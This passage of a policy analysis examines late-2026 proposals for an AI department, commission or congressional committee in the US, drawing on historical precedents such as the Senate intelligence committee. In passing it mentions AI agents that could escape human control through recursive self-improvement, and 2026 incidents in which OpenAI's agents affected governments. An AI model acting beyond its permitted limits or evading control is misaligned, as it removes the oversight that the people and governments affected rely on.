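Congress can also create departments quickly, but usually by combining existing agencies. The Department of Energy opened in October 1977, less than two months after President Jimmy Carter signed the law creating it. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after its founding law was enacted in 2002, then absorbed 22 agencies. An AI department would have few existing staff to absorb, so it would probably take longer to become useful. A separate June 2026 bill to create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence went to the House Oversight Committee,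 according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9323 (119th) Legislative Design*. That committee handles government organisation and has no particular expertise in AI.

The president would control either a department or an office. This has some advantages in an emergency, when someone needs to decide quickly and voters should know whom to blame. But a president who opposed the law could appoint a secretary who enforced it weakly. An office is also easier to redirect, as the Trump administration did when it renamed the AI Safety Institute and changed its priorities.

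An independent commission usually has several members from both parties, who serve fixed terms that end in different years. Traditionally the president could dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglecting their duties. A commission should therefore change direction more slowly after an election. Truman disliked this independence in 1945 and preferred atomic energy commissioners he could remove. Such independence may be hard to guarantee now, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several commissions while they challenged their dismissals in court.

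Recruitment depends more on pay and interesting work than on the type of body. A department might attract some people because its secretary would sit in the cabinet and could argue for its budget. The Energy Department already owns laboratories with powerful computers and staff who have security clearance. Contractors run most of these laboratories, so those laboratories do not have to follow normal government pay scales. A part-time commission can appoint people who keep their other jobs, which makes it easier to attract leading experts but harder to avoid conflicts of interest.

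The AI industry could capture a new department, an office in an existing department or an independent commission. A department that dealt only with AI would become more important as the industry grew. The Commerce Department exists partly to help American business, and the Energy Department uses AI in its own research and wants companies to help it do more. Members of an independent commission can watch each other, but critics still accused the Atomic Energy Commission of promoting the industry it regulated. Rules on who can serve, where they can work afterwards and what they must publish would probably protect against capture more than the body's name or place in government.

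Congress could also start with an office and decide on a permanent body later, as Hawley and Blumenthal proposed. Officials would then have up to about nine months of test results before recommending a new agency. AI can change a lot in that time, so the office would need the power to stop a dangerous release or training run in the meantime. Their bill does not provide that power.

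## September–December 2026: proposals for a committee on AI in the US Congress

Between September and early December 2026, at least seven Democrats in Congress called for a new committee on AI. Ruben Gallego, Ben Ray Luján and John Hickenlooper wanted one in the Senate, and Bill Foster and Ted Lieu wanted one in the House. Chris Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin preferred a joint committee of both chambers, as did the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Republicans controlled Congress when the first proposals appeared and could ignore them. Democrats won both chambers in November, so their leaders can hold a vote on creating a committee once the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

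### The proposals before the election

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, then called for urgent action.

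Two days later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the Senate's party leaders, Republican John Thune and Democrat Chuck Schumer, asking them to support a select committee from the start of the next Congress. The committee would have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power, and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations", according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. It would have to hold hearings on national security, jobs, children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections, infrastructure, energy, and how America could stay ahead in AI.

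That list covers most of AI policy, so the committee would overlap with many other Senate committees. The word "recommendations" suggests that other committees would still handle the bills. Gallego argued that Congress could act before experts agreed on how likely a disaster was or when it might happen. This is a fair argument for a committee, which costs little and can revise its views, but it would be a weaker argument for a ban.

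By June, a House Democratic panel that included Lieu was considering which AI policies to take up if the party won a majority, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). In September, Lieu and Foster, a physicist from Illinois, led a push for a House select committee with subpoena power. LaCasse, citing Politico, reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was open to it. Solender reported at about the same time that Jeffries had not decided, but that most sources thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance.

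The senior Democrat on one existing committee supported the House plan but thought Coxon was wrong about extinction. Speaking anonymously, the member said it would be "a waste" for the committee's own staff to learn about AI in depth when a select committee could do the work for them. A new committee could win votes from members who disagree about the danger, because it would save them work.

On 29 September, Senator Luján of New Mexico, who had sponsored a 2023 bill to revive Congress's technology office, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. He wanted it to coordinate AI policy and help Congress keep up with the technology, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026).

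In early September, Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate. People close to the talks said it was the only realistic chance of passing such a law before the election, and thought the senators might introduce it within a week. But on the day of Luján's announcement, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

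The stalled talks support Luján's argument that the Senate needs a better way to work on AI, but it is hard to know whether a select committee would have done better. The same senators would still have had to agree on the bill, and a committee cannot make its chamber's leaders hold a vote.

### The election and the contest for Senate leader

The midterm elections made these proposals much more practical. In the House, a united majority can create a select committee without the other party's votes. Creating one in the Senate is harder, because opponents can usually prolong debate on a resolution until 60 senators vote to end it. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to have as many as 56 seats, so they might need at least four Republican votes, which gives them a practical reason to make the committee bipartisan.

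On 12 November, Senator Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would challenge Schumer for majority leader. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) cites a count of 16 Democratic senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen and three who opposed Schumer without choosing an alternative. About 31 were undecided or had not made their views clear. With 56 senators voting, a candidate would need 29, so both men had good reason to make promises to undecided colleagues.

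Senator Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates on 19 November, asking for a plan to regulate AI from the leader's first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested outside evaluation of AI systems, clear rules for holding companies accountable, and perhaps a ban on recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that the Senate should "consider" a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology. The committee would complement the existing ones and keep attention on AI.

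Hickenlooper also thought the committee would help present Democrats as the party Americans could trust on AI. This is hard to reconcile with Gallego's plan for leaders from both parties, because Republicans would have little reason to join a committee they expected to help Democrats in the 2028 presidential election. A committee seeking publicity might also prefer dramatic hearings to the slow work of drafting a law.

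By 23 November Van Hollen had answered Hickenlooper in a public letter, promising to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, set up a bipartisan joint committee and give existing committees a stronger role in overseeing the industry. The joint committee would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation, since AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. Van Hollen also wanted to revive the technology office, require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and ban recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control.

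A few days earlier, Van Hollen had complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier". *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he wanted to change its procedures so that powerful companies could not delay bills indefinitely. Changing the procedures might matter more than creating a new committee. Since 2023 members have written many AI bills that never reached a vote, and a joint committee's bills could be delayed just as long.

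Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had spent months working with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda for January. The spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" but did not mention a new committee. Schumer had tried this before, through closed forums in 2023, but ended up leaving most of the work to the standing committees. He may be more likely to succeed with a Democratic House, but President Trump can still veto the legislation.

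The contest therefore gave senators a choice between two approaches, but the two were more alike than they sound. Van Hollen's plan also relied on existing committees, and Schumer's statement did not rule out a new one. Promises made during a leadership race are easy to abandon afterwards, but Van Hollen's letter is public, and senators could remind him of it if he won.

### Proposals for a joint committee

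Slotkin, a Michigan senator who supported Van Hollen, went further in an interview with TIME on 6 December. She called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She also proposed a joint committee on AI safety, modelled on the atomic energy committee of 1946 (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development Chip Sales to China*).

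The next day Slotkin (2026) wrote that the committee should have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can pass a law by itself, so she probably meant that it should be able to send bills to both chambers, as the atomic energy committee could. If so, hers is the only one of the members' proposals that clearly asks for that power.

Slotkin argued that the country had dealt with a dangerous new technology before, when it put limits on nuclear energy. The comparison is good for how Congress organises itself. But AI companies, unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, have no duty to keep a committee informed, so an AI committee might have to rely on subpoenas.

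The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee with a much narrower subject. It presents the committee as the best chance for action on "the danger of automated AI R&D", or recursive self-improvement. A committee with this focus would take little jurisdiction from existing committees, none of which has long handled the subject.

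METR's findings about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic would also give the committee something to study immediately. But a mandate limited to automated research might not cover a case like the Medicare breach. Members would have to either widen the mandate, which would bring back the conflicts with other committees, or leave such cases to those committees.

### What the proposals specify

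The table compares the members' proposals, except for Luján's brief call for a Senate committee. It is based on Gallego's press release, Hickenlooper's letter, Slotkin's post, and the articles by LaCasse, Solender, Giella and Popli. "Not stated" means that these sources do not give the detail.

| | Gallego | Foster and Lieu | Hickenlooper | Van Hollen | Slotkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber | Senate | House | Senate | Both | Both |
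| Party balance | Members and leaders from both parties; no numbers | Not stated | Not stated | Bipartisan; no numbers | Bipartisan; no numbers |
| Subpoena power | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Right to report bills | Would recommend legislation | Not stated | Not stated | Would develop legislation; not stated whether it could report it | Apparently yes |
| Subject | AI in general, with a list of required hearings | AI in general | AI in general | AI in general | AI safety |
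| Staff | Not stated | Not stated | "Resources", with no number | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lifespan | Starts in January 2027; no end date | Would start after a Democratic win; no end date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A bipartisan committee could be structured in several ways. If each party had half the seats, either could block a subpoena, which might protect a company with friends in one party. If Democrats had a majority, they could investigate without Republican support, but Republicans might dismiss the findings. The Senate's intelligence committee gives the majority party one extra seat and makes a member of the minority vice chair, a compromise that could also work for AI.

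Subpoenas would be especially useful for AI because most of the leading developers are American. A congressional committee could order OpenAI to produce the kind of logs that Australia's parliament could not easily get. OpenAI might still argue for weeks or months about what to hand over, and members would need staff who could tell whether anything important was missing.

None of the five proposals says how many staff the committee would have. An AI committee could try to borrow experts from the government, as the atomic energy committee did, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has few to spare. Without specialists, the committee would probably depend on company witnesses to explain their own systems, as senators did in 2023.

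The choice of chamber affects how hard the committee would be to create. A joint committee needs the agreement of both chambers but not necessarily the president's, because they can create one by concurrent resolution, which does not go to him. The committee might struggle if different parties controlled the House and the Senate, but no election could cause that before January 2029, so it would have at least two years to establish itself.

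### Who would lose work to a new committee

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the new Congress begins, said that moving AI away from the standing committees "makes no sense". Those committees already have staff, rules and draft bills, while a new one would spend its first months hiring and arguing about procedure. If AI is as urgent as the supporters of a select committee believe, that delay would be a serious drawback. Standing committees can also already investigate companies, as Josh Hawley planned to do through his subcommittee after the attack on Hugging Face.

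Cruz also had a personal reason to object, since his committee would lose influence. The committee's record gives his argument little support, because it has been slow with AI bills under both parties, though there may have been good reasons not to pass them.

Some incoming Democratic chairs worried about losing the work they had done during years in the minority. Some had bills ready for January, and a chair who had negotiated with Republicans over a testing bill would not want to start again in front of a different committee. Solender reported that some House members privately complained that a select committee could clash with their own committees over jurisdiction.

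Supporters have offered these chairs some reassurance. Hickenlooper wants a committee that complements the chairs' committees, and Van Hollen would give those committees more oversight work. A select committee could also begin with their draft bills, or leave finished bills alone and take up questions that nobody has started on. But leaving more work to other committees would make it less effective at addressing divided responsibility.

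Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, reasonably asked for specifics. Committee chairs cannot tell what they would lose until a resolution sets out which bills the new committee would receive. A vague proposal attracts supporters more easily at first, as the senators who wanted an AI agency found in 2023, but the disagreements return when someone has to write the text.

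Thomas Massie, a Republican representative from Kentucky who is leaving Congress, doubted that any of this would help. He said technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians' campaigns, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. His argument also applies to standing committees. A specialised committee might be more vulnerable because companies would have only a small group of members to win over, although journalists could also track donations to those members more easily.

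### The Senate intelligence committee, 1976

Congress has argued before about whether to create a new committee. In 1975 the Senate created a temporary committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency had plotted to kill foreign leaders and that the agencies had spied on Americans. It recommended a permanent committee to oversee the agencies.

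The committees that already handled intelligence did not want to give it up. The Senate Rules Committee proposed a weaker version of the new committee, without the right to report bills, but the full Senate restored that right. In May 1976 it voted 72 to 22 to create the Select Committee on Intelligence, which is permanent despite its name.

Two rules helped settle the dispute by letting the rival committees keep some influence. The Senate reserved eight of the 15 seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, two from each. If the new committee reported a bill that touched another committee's subject, the other committee could ask to examine it for up to 30 days.

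The intelligence committee has lasted for 50 years, and each year it writes a bill authorising the agencies' work, which Congress usually passes. But the 9/11 Commission's criticisms suggest that permanence and the right to report bills did not guarantee good oversight.

This is probably the best precedent for an AI committee that can report bills. Reserved seats for the Commerce, Judiciary, Armed Services and Homeland Security committees might reassure their chairs. However, the annual bill matters to the intelligence agencies because they depend on public money. A bill authorising an AI office's work would give a committee influence over the office, but very little over Anthropic or OpenAI.

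The timing also differed, because Church's committee had spent more than a year gathering evidence before the Senate decided what a permanent committee should do. Most of the public evidence about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the companies, METR and the governments that OpenAI's agents affected. Congress could follow the example of 1976 and start with a temporary investigation, but this would delay some legislation.

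### The House homeland security committee, 2003–05

After Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, the House set up a Select Committee on Homeland Security in January 2003 to oversee it. The committee could report bills related to the law that created the department. Its 50 members included the chairs of several other committees that also claimed jurisdiction over homeland security.

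Unlike the Senate's reserved seats for intelligence, this arrangement put the chairs on a committee that might permanently take work from them. The select committee reported few bills in its two years. Its tasks included studying how the House should organise its work on homeland security, and in 2004 it recommended a permanent committee.

The House agreed in January 2005, but other committees kept important parts of the subject. Transportation, for example, kept the Coast Guard, and Judiciary kept immigration policy. In 2005 and 2017 the House passed bills authorising all of the department's work, but neither became law. The 9/11 Commission had counted 88 committees and subcommittees across Congress to which the department's leaders reported before the reform. The new committee did not solve that problem, because most of the others could still claim some of the department's work.

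This history supports the chairs who fear a long fight, and it should also worry supporters of a new committee. The right to report bills mattered much less because so many other committees could handle the same bills. AI affects at least as many committees as homeland security did. If Congress wanted an AI committee to write laws, it would have to decide at the start which subjects other committees must give up.

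### The House climate committee, 2007–11

In 2007 the new Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi, wanted a select committee on climate change. The strongest opposition came from John Dingell, a fellow Democrat who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee and had long defended the car industry in his home state, Michigan. He compared such committees to feathers on a fish. Pelosi agreed that the new committee would not be able to report bills, and the House approved it in March by 269 votes to 150.

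The Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming could hold hearings and issue subpoenas. In 2008 it subpoenaed the Environmental Protection Agency for documents about greenhouse gases. Its chair, Edward Markey, then helped write a large climate bill, which the House passed 219 to 212 in June 2009 but the Senate never voted on. Republicans won the House in 2010 and let the committee close in January 2011.

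The bill went through the Energy and Commerce Committee, not the select committee. By then Henry Waxman, who wanted stronger climate laws, had taken the chair from Dingell in a vote of House Democrats. Markey also ran the subcommittee that handled the bill. The select committee may have prepared members and the public for the bill, but replacing Dingell probably mattered more.

Foster and Lieu's plan most closely resembles the climate committee. A new Democratic majority would again create a House committee on a subject its voters care about, despite some resistance from its own senior members. If Foster and Lieu have to give up the right to report bills to get the committee approved, they will need allies in charge of the committees that still have that right. They might also learn from the end of the climate committee, which had little protection once the House changed hands, partly because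 so few Republicans had wanted it.

### The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, since 2023

Republicans created a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, a week after they took control of the House. The vote was 365 to 65, with most Democrats in favour. The committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas but cannot report bills.

It has still influenced legislation. In March 2024 its chair, Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50–0 two days later, and it became law in April as part of a larger package. A select committee can therefore get a law passed quickly if its leaders agree, a standing committee helps and the subject already has support in both parties. It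 is less clear whether the law achieved its aim, because President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it in 2025.

The House Select Committee on the CCP already works on AI. In June 2025 it held a hearing on why American AI must lead (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). In April 2026 a witness from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, testified to the committee about the theft of American AI technology (Mahmood, 2026, in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). A House select committee on AI would therefore have to share some of its subject with the CCP committee, if the new majority keeps both.

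The China committee is an encouraging example for those who, like Gallego, want a committee that recommends laws. But almost every member of Congress could agree that the Chinese government should not control a popular American app. There is less agreement about AI. Trump has rejected international control of the technology, Bernie Sanders wants to ban its most advanced forms, and many members fall in between. The leaders of an AI committee might find it much harder to sponsor the same bill.

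### The position in early December

Neither chamber had created a committee on AI by 7 December. Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress when the Associated Press reported on the idea of a committee on 20 November (*Senator proposes select committee on AI*, 2026). Van Hollen and Slotkin had since backed a joint committee, but the published outlines still did not specify how many members it would have, what it would cost or which bills it would receive.

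Three House members, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, were launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Newsweek. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest. It does not need anyone's approval to form, but it is weaker than a committee because it cannot issue subpoenas or report bills. The new caucus could still bring together Republicans and Democrats who might later serve on a committee, and it already had a Republican leader, which none of the committee proposals had.

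The public would probably accept some action on AI. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI systems. The poll is not evidence that they want a new committee, and few voters are likely to care which committee writes the rules.

The House could act first. It adopts its rules when a new Congress begins, and in 2003 it used that vote to create the homeland security committee. If Jeffries supports Foster and Lieu's plan, Democrats could include it in the rules on 3 January, or pass a separate resolution later, as they did for climate in 2007. The Senate does not adopt new rules every two years, so its next majority leader would have to schedule a resolution and, if opponents tried to block it, find the votes to end debate.
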